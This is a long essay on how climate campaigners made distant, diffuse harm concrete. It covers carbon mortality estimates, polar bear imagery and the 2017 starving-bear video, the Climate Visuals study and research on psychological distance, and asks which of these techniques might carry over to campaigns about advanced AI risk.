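# How climate campaigners made distant, diffuse harm concrete, and what carries over to advanced AI

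## Why climate harm was hard to campaign on

Climate change is the warming of the planet by carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, and the resulting changes in weather, seas and living things. Since the late 1980s, environmental groups, scientists, island governments, doctors and schoolchildren have campaigned for governments to cut emissions of these gases. For much of that time, they were asking people to make immediate sacrifices to prevent harm that lay mostly in the future. They learned to make their case with photographs, disaster science, testimony from exposed places, school strikes and deadlines. Some people who fear catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope to borrow these techniques. Whether they can depends a good deal on what made climate change hard to campaign on. The quickest way to see that difficulty is to follow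 a single tonne of gas to the person it hurts.

### From a tonne of gas to a death

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a chimney soon mixes into the whole atmosphere and traps heat, wherever it was emitted. *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects*, by Abram, Maher and colleagues, uses an estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The estimate is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Warming is nearly proportional to emissions, so by this estimate one tonne warms the planet by less than half a trillionth of a degree. That makes dangerous heat very slightly worse, and somewhere a person dies who would otherwise have lived longer.

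Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many deaths one extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause by 2100. He added a curve relating warming to death rates to a standard model of the economy and the climate, and got 0.000226 deaths per tonne. At that rate, 4,434 tonnes cause one death in expectation, which is what 3.5 average Americans, or about 146 Nigerians, emit in a lifetime. The figure depends on its assumptions. It assumes 4.1 °C of warming by 2100; if warming stops at 2.4 °C, one death takes 9,318 tonnes. The low end of the range is below zero, meaning that warming would prevent slightly more temperature-related deaths than it caused.

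So the chain holds together, at least as a central estimate. It is still terrible material for a campaign.

Warming from a carbon dioxide emission peaks sooner than people tend to think, but most of the damage comes later, because it accumulates for as long as the gas stays in the air. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its peak warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. The publisher's announcement, IOP Publishing's *CO2 warming effects felt just a decade after being emitted* (2014), described the idea that the main warming takes several decades as a common misconception, and added that the warming can last more than a century. In Bressler's model, each further degree of warming also kills more people than the last. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 kill five people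 between 2046 and 2050, and forty between 2096 and 2100. According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), one extra long-haul flight a year did about $165 of damage worldwide up to 2020, and those same emissions will do about $25,000 more by 2100. People who campaign to cut emissions can show their supporters, at best, a disaster that was a little less bad than it might have been, whereas people who campaign to clean up a river can hope to show theirs a cleaner river before the next election.

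Climate harm was also hard to campaign on because there are so many emitters that each can dismiss its own contribution. The company behind the Scarborough gas project, off north-west Australia, told regulators that its emissions were "negligible" and that nobody could link them to any particular climate impact. Abram and colleagues (2025) calculated that the project will emit 876 million tonnes over its life, which at 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes adds 0.00039 °C of warming. Each degree of warming exposes a further 13.8% of humanity to average annual temperatures above 29 °C, which few people have ever lived with. In a world of 9.5 billion, the project's share is about 516,000 people. The same method gives 484 extra heat deaths in Europe by the end of the century. Accounting for milder winters reduces the net figure to 118 deaths, with a range from 161 lives saved to 851 lost.

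That disposes of "negligible", I think it is fair to say of the central estimates, but it leaves open whose deaths they are.

The company that extracts the gas, the utility that burns it and the household that turns on the heating all contribute to the emissions. Stanford University says that assigning responsibility requires judgments about how to divide it between producers and consumers and which year to start counting from. Its researchers started in 1990 and found that American emissions since then had caused more than $10 trillion in damage, nearly $3 trillion of it inside the United States. A campaigner addressing an American audience is therefore speaking to people who both contribute to the damage and suffer from it.

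Warming changes the odds of disasters, which also makes it hard to blame for any one of them. NASA scientist James Hansen brought global warming to the attention of the US Senate in 1988, during a heat wave and a drought, and many people wrongly thought he was blaming the drought on greenhouse gases. A book from the National Academies Press quotes a letter in which he explained that the greenhouse effect "cannot be blamed for a specific drought, but it alters the probabilities". His "99 percent" remark was about the warming trend, but people mistook it for a claim about the current weather. Scientists have since learned to estimate how much warming changed the odds of a particular disaster (extreme-event attribution), but as Ratner points out in *The Blame Game*, someone still has to persuade non-scientists to take these estimates seriously.

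Nobody can photograph the victims at the end of this chain. The figure of 118 Europeans is the difference between two totals, one with the gas project and one without, and no doctor will ever be able to say which patients they were. Many of the people at risk live far from the biggest emitters, and others are not yet born. Damage as a share of national income is much larger in poor countries, and many of the worst-hit tropical ones lack the health records needed to count the dead.

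### What Keck and Sikkink would have predicted

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied campaigns that cross national borders, such as those against slavery and for human rights. They argued that such campaigns do best when the issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable, identifiable people, and when a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to someone responsible. Torture fits almost perfectly, because there is a named prisoner, an officer who hurt him and a minister who could have stopped it.

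Climate change fits these conditions badly, for reasons Sikkink (2023) discusses in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*. It threatened bodily harm, but she writes that until recently people regarded that harm as something for the distant future. The victims were a statistical category rather than identifiable people. Emissions caused harm indirectly, by altering the atmosphere and the weather in ways that made harm more likely. People also saw climate change as a structural problem so complex that campaigners struggled to single out anyone as responsible. Sikkink adds a further condition, that the target should be morally or materially vulnerable to pressure, and judges that neither the fossil fuel companies nor the most powerful resisting states have yet proved to be so.

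This theory deserves some caution because it comes from comparing historical campaigns, and Sikkink concedes that scholars still can't fully explain when a new norm (a shared understanding of how one ought to behave) suddenly spreads. One of her own examples also doesn't fit the theory perfectly. She credits a "nuclear taboo" with making the first use of nuclear weapons less likely, even though nuclear annihilation is a hypothetical harm. However, people who feared it could point to the bombing of Hiroshima.

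Whether an issue meets these conditions also depends partly on how it is presented. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who is responsible and what should follow. Early climate groups mostly used a scientific frame, in which the problem was a concentration of gas and more or less everyone was responsible. Justice frames began to appear between 2007 and 2009. Sikkink favours one that treats fossil fuels themselves as the wrong and the companies that sell them as deliberate wrongdoers, which considerably shortens the causal chain between the harm and those responsible. Some professional climate organisations dismiss such campaigns as a distraction from carbon pricing, which they consider the correct remedy.

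### From forecast to observed harm

Climate harm became a present problem as well as a future one. On 23 June 1988 Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect "has been detected, and it is changing our climate now", according to a transcript hosted by the Pulitzer Center. His testimony was a claim of detection as well as the prediction people often remember. But he reported detecting warming rather than identifying people it had hurt, and he allowed that some of the finer signals were "at best just beginning to emerge".

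That year turned out to be the hottest since instrumental records began. New records followed in 1990, 1998, 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018). The IPCC was slower to strengthen its language. Its first reports, in 1990, warned of "potentially serious consequences". In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, which was still a statement about temperature rather than injury. By February 2022, the panel called the evidence of harm to humanity and the planet "unequivocal", as Malay Mail (2022) reported. A year later Sikkink wrote that extreme weather was now causing bodily harm, and that this might speed up the politics.

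Most of the predicted damage has yet to happen. The Stanford researchers estimate that emissions from Saudi Aramco's oil between 1988 and 2015 had cost the world $3 trillion by 2020, and will have cost $64 trillion by 2100 if they stay in the atmosphere. Campaigners can now point to real victims, but they are still asking for action mainly on behalf of future ones.

### What counts as a technique working

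When a newspaper prints a photograph of a flooded street, the least it can achieve is attention, meaning that people look at it. If enough of them then rank climate higher among the problems they think important, its salience has risen. Both are separate from belief, which is whether people accept that emissions made the flood more likely, and from concern, which is whether that worries them. Policy support means that they say in a survey that they approve of a specific measure, such as a carbon tax. Behaviour is what they do, such as voting, marching, giving money or replacing the boiler. Law is what a government enacts and enforces.

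These outcomes roughly follow one another, and a campaign can lose people at every stage. Someone may accept the science for thirty years and never rank it above the price of petrol. But not every law needs the whole public to go through these stages. Sikkink compares the small Green parties that win costly climate policies from their coalition partners to the "Saints", a group in the British parliament of the early nineteenth century who made abolishing the slave trade and slavery a condition of their support for the government. A technique that doesn't change average opinion may still matter if it creates a determined minority.

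The kind of evidence matters as much as the rung. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the message. But most such experiments measure what people say in a survey a few minutes later, which is weak evidence about votes or laws. Correlational studies can measure how people behave outside an experiment. Sikkink cites evidence that people who live through extreme weather become more concerned, more favourable to climate policy and in some cases readier to vote Green. But flooded towns may have differed from dry ones before the flood, so researchers need before-and-after figures, or a case where chance decided which towns flooded, to get closer to a cause.

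Small qualitative studies are useful for finding out why a message is effective. Ratner describes one in which Oxford researchers discussed attribution findings with groups of no more than four people, all already highly concerned about climate change. Such a study can suggest which wording people find clear, but it provides little evidence of how unconcerned people would react. The weakest evidence is a campaigner's impression that a speech or an image "changed everything". Campaigners know things that surveys miss, but they mostly meet people the speech moved, and they remember the images that became famous.

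### Advanced AI, and the question to ask of each technique

Advanced AI risk is the possibility of catastrophe from highly capable AI systems, either because people lose control of them or because somebody uses them to do enormous damage. Present AI harm, by contrast, is harm that people already attribute to systems in use, such as lost jobs, injury to children or unauthorised intrusions into computer networks. As with climate change, experts are warning about advanced AI before the worst has happened, the gains arrive now, the losses would fall largely on people who had no say, and no country can solve the problem alone. But climate campaigners could rely on a physical relation between tonnes of emissions and degrees of warming, while there is no agreed formula for estimating the probability of disaster from a model's capabilities. However, few companies build the most capable AI systems,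 so far fewer parties could be held responsible than for climate change.

For each climate technique, it is therefore useful to ask what harm was already visible when campaigners first used it. Harm can be visible before anyone can trace it to climate change. In the summer of 1988, Americans could see a drought and Hansen could see a warming trend, but nobody could show that the warming had caused the drought. A technique that moved people under those conditions is a better candidate for AI than one that depended on evidence such as a flooded house or a death certificate. Early use alone is not enough to show this, because campaigners may have used a technique for years before there was enough visible harm for it to work.

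## Choosing images: from polar bears to people

Nobody can photograph a statistical victim, so for a long time many campaigners used images of polar bears instead. The polar bear became a visual icon, an image so widely repeated that it stands for the whole issue.

### How the bear got the job

Accounts differ on when the polar bear began to symbolize climate change. Corner, Webster and colleagues, in *Climate Visuals*, trace it to a decision by activists in the 1980s, whereas O'Neill (2017), in *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery*, credits ecologists who drew attention to the bears' prospects in the early 1990s. Born (2019), in *Bearing Witness?*, traced the bears' changing image in National Geographic. The magazine's pictures first gave the bears human qualities so that readers could identify with them, then tied them to an endangered Arctic, and finally made them ambassadors for the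 climate.

The polar bear suited campaigners because one picture could show the whole causal chain. Bears hunt seals from sea ice, and warming melts the ice, so a bear on a small floe in open water needs very little explanation. The bear also gave people a single, recognisable victim to feel sorry for, which charts could not do.

The polar bear also worked as an image before much harm had been observed. *Heart-Wrenching Video Shows Starving Polar Bear on Iceless Land* (Gibbens, 2017) summarises a 2002 World Wildlife Fund report, which found that bears were coming ashore earlier and staying longer, and that most of those studied showed signs of starvation by the end of summer, though extinction was still a prediction. So campaigners were using the bear well before they could point to particular people hurt by warming.

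The polar bear's drawbacks as an image became clear later. In British workshops that O'Neill and a colleague described in a 2009 paper, participants judged the bear the least relevant of six climate icons, although many felt strongly attached to it. Polar bears live far from nearly everyone, pictures of them usually include no people, and viewers can't do anything for them. Sympathy for the bear also tended not to extend to climate change itself. One member of Corner and colleagues' discussion groups said, "I might donate for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming."

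The polar bear image also lost its force over time. In 2010 the journal *Science* illustrated a letter defending the integrity of climate science with a picture of a polar bear that turned out to be Photoshopped, and had to replace it after a controversy. In 2017 a British newspaper ran an April Fool's story about polar bears fleeing to Scotland.

### The starving bear of 2017

In the summer of 2017 the photographer Paul Nicklen came across an emaciated polar bear on Somerset Island, in the Canadian Arctic. He called in a team from SeaLegacy, the conservation group he had founded with the photographer Cristina Mittermeier, and they filmed the bear dragging a back leg and looking for food among rubbish. Nicklen posted the footage on 5 December with the words "This is what starvation looks like." Two days later National Geographic published it with subtitles that began "This is what climate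 change looks like." Mittermeier (2018) writes in *Starving-Polar-Bear Photographer Recalls What Went Wrong* that it became the most viewed video ever on the magazine's website. She and her colleagues estimated that it reached 2.5 billion people.

Nobody knew why the bear was starving. In *Did Climate Change Kill a Polar Bear?*, Holland reports that Jeff Higdon, an Arctic wildlife biologist, objected that bear numbers in the region were considered stable and that the ice there normally disappears in summer. Higdon guessed that the bear had bone cancer, and said the crew should have called a conservation officer, who could have had it put down and examined. Steven Amstrup, a polar bear scientist, told Anchorage Daily News (2017) that it would be "incorrect" to say that warming was clearly killing this bear. In the 1980s he had seen a young bear in the same condition, which had apparently never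 learned to hunt. According to National Geographic's *Your Questions About Our Starving Polar Bear Video Answered* (2017), it was nearly impossible to confirm or rule out disease without a post-mortem.

None of this cast doubt on the general claim. Tandon and Pidcock's *Polar bears and climate change* found a clear scientific consensus that bears have more trouble hunting, mating and breeding as the ice melts. In Science Feedback's *National Geographic video of starving polar bear should have clarified uncertain link*, Amstrup wrote that starvation is already the main cause of death among wild polar bears and will become more common. So warming will raise the rate of starvation, but this bear might have starved anyway. In 1988, Hansen had said much the same about droughts.

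A photograph can't show that. O'Neill explains that pictures can't state causes, so viewers infer a cause from whatever is in the frame, and that they often treat a photograph as a direct record of reality. Viewers who see a thin bear on bare ground can easily conclude that missing ice made it thin. Only the caption could have corrected this mistaken inference, but National Geographic's caption confirmed it.

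The magazine changed the text in June 2018 and later admitted that it "went too far". Mittermeier wrote that "we were looking for a picture that foretold the future", and blamed the caption. Blaming the caption is partly fair, since DW's *Starving polar bear video goes viral* quotes her saying at the time that nobody knew why the bear was starving. But Mix FM Fiji's *Polar bear video* also quotes her calling the dying animal "the face of climate change".

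Before the correction, people who deny climate change had already cited Higdon's guess as proof that cancer, rather than warming, was killing polar bears in general. He called this his biggest regret. The video could have carried an accurate caption. In NRDC's *The Polar Bear, Climate Change’s Poster Child, Ignites Controversy*, the conservationist Geoff York says that the cause of this bear's starvation is unknown, but that scientists expect to see such sights more often in a warming world. A caption like that would have made the video duller, but it would have held up to fact-checking.

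### Pictures that alarm and pictures that encourage

Other pictures have problems too. O'Neill's review sorts climate imagery into recurring types: identifiable people, climate impacts, energy and pollution, protest, and science. In a sample of American, British and Australian newspapers from 2011, 48% of climate articles included a picture of an identifiable person. Pictures of politicians alone made up 28% of the images, while pictures of future energy, such as solar panels, made up less than 7%.

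O'Neill and three colleagues studied how people react to these types of image using Q-method, in which participants sort a set of items and researchers look for shared patterns in the sorting. They had people in the US, the UK and Australia sort press photographs, and looked at how important each one made climate change feel and how able it made people feel to do something about it (self-efficacy). Another team found largely the same pattern in Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

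| Picture | Feeling that climate change is important | Feeling able to act |
|---|---|---|
| Leading politicians | Lower | Lower, though not in every country |
| Floods, melting ice, drought-cracked ground | Higher | Lower |
| Polar bear | Fairly high | Not raised |
| Temperature graph | Somewhat higher | No effect |
| Solar panels, wind farms, electric cars | Little effect | Higher |

Hardly any picture raised both feelings, so O'Neill advises showing climate impacts to people who have never paid attention to climate change, and clean energy to those who already care and want to know what to do. Newspapers, meanwhile, were filling their climate pages with pictures of politicians, which were poor at raising either feeling.

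A 2016 experiment by Hart and Feldman, which O'Neill also reviews, gives some reason to doubt the trade-off. They showed a large panel of Americans mocked-up news stories with different pictures. Pictures of a flood, a row of smokestacks and a climate march had no detectable effect on either feeling. Pictures of solar panels did make people feel more able to act, but they appeared beside text about actions to address climate change.

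O'Neill suggests that the difference in methods may explain the conflict, which seems likely. People sorting photographs compare them with one another, and can report that the flood feels more important than the wind farm without having changed their minds about anything. Newspaper readers see one picture next to a story. So the sorting studies, which cover six Western countries, are good evidence about how pictures differ, but Hart and Feldman's experiment is better evidence about what a single picture does to a reader, which may be very little.

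### The Climate Visuals study

The best-known practical advice on climate pictures comes from Climate Outreach, a British charity whose researchers led the *Climate Visuals* study in 2015. Corner and colleagues began with four discussion groups, two in London and two in Berlin, in which 32 people discussed dozens of images. The Berlin groups were mostly students and postgraduates, while the London groups were more mixed, with ages from 18 to 80. The team then surveyed 3,014 people, split almost equally between the UK, Germany and the US. Each respondent was randomly assigned six pictures, all showing causes, all showing impacts or all showing solutions, and answered ten questions about each, such as whether it made them want to change their own behaviour.

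They drew seven principles from the two parts together: show real people rather than staged photographs; tell new stories; show the causes of climate change at scale; use impacts for their emotional power, but give people something to do about them; pick local but serious impacts; be very careful with protest pictures; and understand your audience.

The discussion group and survey results differed most on the polar bear. People in the groups were sick of it, but in the survey it came first of 24 pictures, both for how well people felt they understood it and for how much it made them want to change their behaviour. Smokestacks came second on both.

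Corner and colleagues' explanation is that the survey captured quick reactions and the groups captured considered ones, which is plausible. But most people react quickly to a news photograph, and Climate Outreach's later case against the bear relies heavily on what 32 people said in the groups. The charity concedes that bears make people want to act, though more to help the bear than to deal with the cause. Based on the same data, a campaign trying to reach people who know nothing about the subject could reasonably keep the bear.

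The finding about protest images is also limited, because the survey tested only one protest photograph, of a man with his face painted blue. Only images of Barack Obama and David Cameron were worse at getting their meaning across. People who were worried about climate change liked the protest photograph no more than sceptics did. The discussion groups saw a wider range of protest pictures and were scathing about most of them, calling the protesters hypocrites or "hipsters trying to be cool". They thought better of protesters whom climate change had directly affected.

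Other research is more favourable to protest pictures. O'Neill's sorting study found that one did reasonably well in Britain at making the issue feel important, and an American study found that one aroused positive emotions. So campaigners have good reason to doubt that pictures of protesters in face paint will win over strangers, but much less reason to avoid pictures of marches altogether. People's dislike of protest photographs also doesn't show that protests fail, because a march may be aimed at a minister rather than at newspaper readers.

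Campaigners had not been choosing their pictures this way. *Power of images to shape climate change perceptions* (Corner, 2016) describes a review of nearly 300 images published around the 2015 Paris climate summit. Almost all showed either politicians and negotiators inside the building or staged protests outside it, some with activists in polar bear costumes.

### Four decisions, in order

Campaigners choosing an image first have to decide whether to show climate change's impacts, causes or solutions. In the *Climate Visuals* survey, images of impacts scored highest as a group on questions about taking or supporting action. Images of solutions mostly made people feel good, and children celebrating their school's solar panels drew the warmest response of all.

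Causes are the trickiest to show, because viewers may see themselves in the picture. The discussion groups resisted a picture of an English family around a large car ("It's normal," said one German participant) and couldn't see what a man eating meat had to do with the climate. A jammed motorway worked better because it showed the same behaviour as the family car without singling anyone out. The usual advice to pair a frightening impact with something people can do about it is sensible, but survey participants saw the pictures one at a time, so the survey didn't test the pairing.

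Campaigners also have to choose between images of nearby and distant harm. Photographs of floods in recognisable places made climate change feel more immediate to the groups and produced some of the survey's highest support for government action. They also appealed to people on the political right, who reacted less to distant disasters. But a nearby flood can look trivial. One participant, shown a man knee-deep in water in Britain, said the man would "get money from insurance or whatever". These reactions to photographs can't settle whether reducing psychological distance (how remote the harm feels) changes minds.

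On the choice between a face and a landscape, Corner and colleagues advise showing one or two people, with visible emotion and preferably looking into the camera. The discussion groups responded strongly to pictures of a man caught in a flood in Pakistan and of a Nigerian man looking into the lens with a fire behind him, though few participants understood what was happening in the second picture.

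The survey gives this advice less support than one might expect. The picture of the man in the flood ranked 14th of 24 for making people want to change their behaviour, behind smokestacks, deforestation and a melting glacier. The pictures differ in much more than whether they contain a face, so this isn't a clean test, but it does suggest that a face can hold people's attention without showing them what the picture is about.

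The last decision is whether to pose the picture. The groups reacted most strongly against anything staged. They laughed at a smiling family watching a man fit draught excluders, and called the solar-panel children "gimmicky". They preferred a man rolling out loft insulation because he looked as if he was doing some work. In the survey, he was one of the few subjects who motivated people on the right more than people on the left. The picture of Cameron posing with a husky came last for making people want to change their behaviour.

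However, the groups could see a posed image as authentic. They liked one of a child in Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, holding up a sign asking the world for help. They accepted it because they believed the child really was in danger.

### The trouble with human victims

According to *Polar Bear Photos Are Losing Their Power as Climate Change Visuals*, PetaPixel's summary of a BBC report, pictures of floods, heatwaves and other disasters that hurt people directly had replaced the bear as the leading images of the climate crisis by 2023. Climate Outreach says that the BBC and the *Guardian* deliberately moved away from bears. This change depended on harm already happening. Campaigners could use the bear while the damage was mostly a forecast, but to show a flooded family as victims of climate change, they needed a flood and some grounds for connecting it to emissions. Without those grounds,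 they would repeat the mistake of the 2017 caption, with a person instead of a bear.

People, unlike bears, also have an interest in how they are portrayed. Aid agencies have long used pictures of children asking for help, and critics have objected for decades that these pictures present poor people as helpless. Climate pictures can rely on the same stereotype. Corner and colleagues' participants assumed that Western flood victims would recover and that people in developing countries would not, and that assumption may explain part of the appeal of the picture of the man in Pakistan. Some of the participants who felt most for him also said there was no point trying to help, since by now he must have drowned or been rescued.

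Consent is just as difficult. Such photographs are effective because they show distress, but a man trapped in floodwater can't discuss where his picture will appear or what cause it will serve. The photographer can ask him afterwards only if he survives and can be found. Corner and colleagues pass on a recommendation, from research on aid agencies, to show people in ways that promote their agency, for instance by including their own words in the image. This at least lets them say what happened to them and makes it harder for a caption writer to decide that for them.

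Leaving people out of the picture doesn't avoid the problem either, as the starving bear showed. Inuit live alongside polar bears, hunt them and eat them. When Leo Ikakhik, a polar bear monitor in Nunavut, told Canadian radio that the animal was probably sick or injured, Mittermeier replied that Inuit made a lot of money from trophy hunting and had an interest in saying the bears were healthy. Madeleine Redfern, the mayor of Iqaluit, Nunavut's capital, answered that communities keep more than 90% of their hunting permits for their own use, and that one bear can provide up to $10,000 worth of meat in places where groceries are scarce and very expensive. The polar bear researcher Andrew Derocher says in the Irish Examiner's *Why it may be time to stop using the polar bear* that scientists used to have a good relationship with Inuit hunters, and that the bear's role as a climate symbol has caused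 a lot of problems.

In Radio Canada International's *National Geographic polar bear apology proves colonialist attitudes towards Inuit remain* (2018), Redfern further complained that National Geographic's account of what had gone wrong discussed the caption at length but still left out the people who live there.

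## Making the harm feel closer, and whether it helps

The people who discussed Climate Outreach's pictures said that floods in places they recognised made climate change feel more immediate. Many campaigners think people do little about climate change because it seems remote, so a message that brings the harm closer should get them to act. Psychologists have been testing that idea for more than a decade, and their results support it much less strongly than the advice campaigners still receive does.

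### Four kinds of distance

The idea borrows from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a 2010 paper. People form mental pictures, or construals, of things they aren't experiencing, and the more distant a thing seems, the more abstract the picture. For example, someone moving house next week thinks about boxes and van hire, while someone moving in five years thinks about a fresh start.

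*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) describes the theory's four dimensions of distance, which are spatial (how far away something is), temporal (how far off in time it is), social (whether it happens to people like oneself) and hypothetical (how uncertain it is). The theory assumes that the four rise and fall together, so that an event in the far future also tends to feel geographically distant.

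Construal level theory is mainly about what people consider when they make decisions. They weigh concrete details, such as costs and benefits, when something feels near, and rely more on general commitments, such as their politics, when it feels far off. The theory doesn't imply that people will do more about a near problem than a distant one. For example, a driver who pictures a carbon tax in detail may well think about paying more for petrol, which could make them less likely to support the tax.

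Communicators drew a simpler lesson, to make the harm feel local, near-term and personal. Climate Communications' *The Psychology of Climate Change* lists distance first among five barriers to engagement identified by the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes. *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, a University of New South Wales article by Ben Newell, a psychologist there, reports that the Australian Psychological Society suggests telling people how many more days of extreme heat their town now gets.

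Suppose a campaign for emission cuts has chosen heatwaves as its subject. It could write the same message in two ways:

| Dimension | Distant version | Near version |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Heatwaves overseas | Heatwaves in your town |
| Time | By the end of the century | Last summer |
| People | Farmers in poor countries | Your parents and neighbours |
| Likelihood | Scientists say this could happen | This has happened |

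The largest test of making climate change feel closer comes from Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Participants read that climate change was already affecting every region of the world, and then read about recent disasters in their own region. Americans read about the 2021 heatwave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then ticked the parts of life that climate change affects on a list where every answer was correct. Finally, they imagined climate change affecting their family and community today and wrote a few sentences about what it would do to them.

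That message needed disasters that had already happened, and some reason to blame them on emissions. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe the disasters as "caused by climate change", a stronger claim than Hansen's point about altered probabilities. But a message can also be local before any harm has occurred. Researchers have shown residents of the San Francisco Bay area maps of where the sea is expected to reach. By 2009, guides were recommending making the harm feel close. Warming was well established by then, but scientists had tied few individual disasters to it.

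### What the surveys showed

Early support for making the harm feel closer came from a survey of 1,822 people in the UK, which Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon published as *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*. People who felt closer to climate change were more concerned about it and more willing to change their own behaviour.

However, most people in the survey already felt close to climate change. They mostly thought it was real, would come soon and would affect their area, though their answers on social distance were mixed. According to the environmental news site Grist, other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,300 times, often as if it had found that people see climate change as distant.

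The link between nearness and willingness to act is also weaker than it looks. One of the statements Spence and her colleagues used to measure distance was "I am uncertain that climate change is really happening." People who agree with that will be less willing to act, and no theory of distance is needed to explain why. Keller and colleagues point out that it is a common problem for such questions to count the same doubt as both scepticism and distance.

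Keller and colleagues found 25 questionnaire studies of this kind. Several linked nearness to willingness to act, but others found no direct link, or found that nearness mattered only because it went with concern. In one study, Fesenfeld and Rinscheid surveyed more than 9,000 Germans and Americans. Those who saw climate change as a present problem were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of measures against eating meat or driving petrol cars. Campaigners would have hoped for more support for policies like these, which require people to give something up.

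### What happened when researchers changed the distance

Surveys can't show whether making harm feel closer changes anything, so researchers began giving some people a near message and others a distant one. In *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) used construal level theory to predict that nearness would change the reasons people relied on, rather than how willing they were to act. They gave 80 British students, and then 330 British residents, either a local or a global account of climate change.

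People who read the local account were no more willing to act or to support climate policy than people who read the global one. But people's judgments depended more on their scepticism after reading the global account, and more on their fear after reading the local one.

This suggests that a message about nearby harm helps with frightened people and does little for calm ones, but the evidence is fragile. In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to make some participants more afraid than others. The predicted pattern appeared only for the fear people reported, not for the fear the researchers tried to induce, and people who report more fear may differ from others in many other ways. The local account also barely made climate change feel closer, so this was a weak test of nearness.

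That last problem was common. Keller and colleagues reviewed 84 studies, 51 of them experiments. Twenty-three of the experiments checked whether describing the harm as near or distant had changed how people pictured it. The descriptions worked on every intended dimension in 13 experiments, worked on some in seven, and failed in three. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues also found in *Whose house is on fire?* that messages stressing social or temporal nearness had inconsistent effects on how distant climate change felt.

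Some researchers had more success with visual tricks that didn't change the facts. They had Canadian students mark the current year on a timeline. A year in the near future looked closer to the present on a line that ran to 2085 than on one that stopped at 2025, and it felt closer to the students too. But making one date feel closer is easier than making climate change as a whole feel closer.

Even when people felt closer to the harm, their behaviour and policy support rarely changed as a direct result. Keller and colleagues found only three experiments in which presenting the harm as near both made it feel closer and raised people's intentions to act. Policy support was higher after the near message in some experiments and after the distant one in others, while several found no difference.

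In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments, and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. They also found that people who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it feel closer doesn't reliably make people do more.

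A review of 27 polls included one from 2019, covering 142 countries, in which nearly 70% of people thought climate change would threaten their own country within 20 years. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports a poll in which 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives. The wording of the question matters a good deal. In a British poll, only 21% said climate change had already affected them significantly. Still, as early as 1997, 48% of respondents to a Gallup poll thought global warming was already happening.

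Of the 30 experiments that van Valkengoed and colleagues examined, more than 80% found no evidence that nearness increased climate action. That is weaker evidence against the technique than it sounds, because small experiments usually fail to detect small effects. A study of 80 students, for example, will nearly always miss a rise in support of two or three points on a hundred-point scale. But small samples can't be the whole explanation. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid also ran an experiment on their 9,000 or so Germans and Americans, and describing the harm as present rather than future did not increase policy support.

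### The 63-country study

Vlasceanu and colleagues had enough participants to detect small effects. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to a control passage from *Great Expectations*. They then measured belief in climate change, support for nine policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. To measure effort, they let participants search pages of 60 numbers for particular combinations, and each finished page paid for a real tree.

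The 11 included a letter to the future as well as the near message. Participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child as a 30-year-old with a family in 2055. They then wrote to the family about what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave them a healthy planet, and about how they hoped to be remembered.

| Outcome | Near message | Letter to the future |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | Up 2.3 points, the most of the 11 | Less effect than the near message |
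| Policy support (0 to 100) | Up, but by less than the letter | Up 2.6 points, the most of the 11 |
| Willingness to share | Up, but by less than a frightening message | Up, but by less than a frightening message |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | Apparently down | Apparently down |

The effects on belief and policy support were small but real. The researchers estimated a 94% chance that the near message's true effect on belief was between 1.6 and 2.9 points, and the same chance that the letter's true effect on policy support was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. The frightening message, a "doom and gloom" account of climate impacts, raised willingness to share by 12.1% but seemed to lower policy support among people who doubted climate change.

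The tree result looks bad for both techniques, but people taking the online survey may have simply lost patience, since the exercises that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the ones that took longest. After allowing for time, the researchers still found a negative effect for some exercises, so boredom may not explain the whole result. They suggest that making the harm vivid may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, though the study can't show whether it did. The results give no sign that nearness made people work harder.

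Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, reply to the sceptical reviews by citing the 63-country study as support for reducing distance. They are right that the near message did best on belief and the letter did best on policy support. But the comparison group read Dickens, so the study shows that a near message about climate change beats no climate message, and that it beat ten other exercises on belief. It doesn't show that the same message would have done worse with disasters on another continent, because no participants read that version.

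It is also hard to attribute the letter's success to a reduced sense of distance alone. Participants spent three minutes describing themselves as people who protect the planet, and someone who has just done that may feel obliged to approve of a carbon tax. An earlier American experiment by Shrum gives the distance explanation some support, since writing such a letter made the future feel closer than writing an essay about climate impacts did. Under either explanation, the letter doesn't depend on any harm having happened yet, so campaigners on a forecast danger such as advanced AI could copy it with little change.

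### Why nearness so often disappoints

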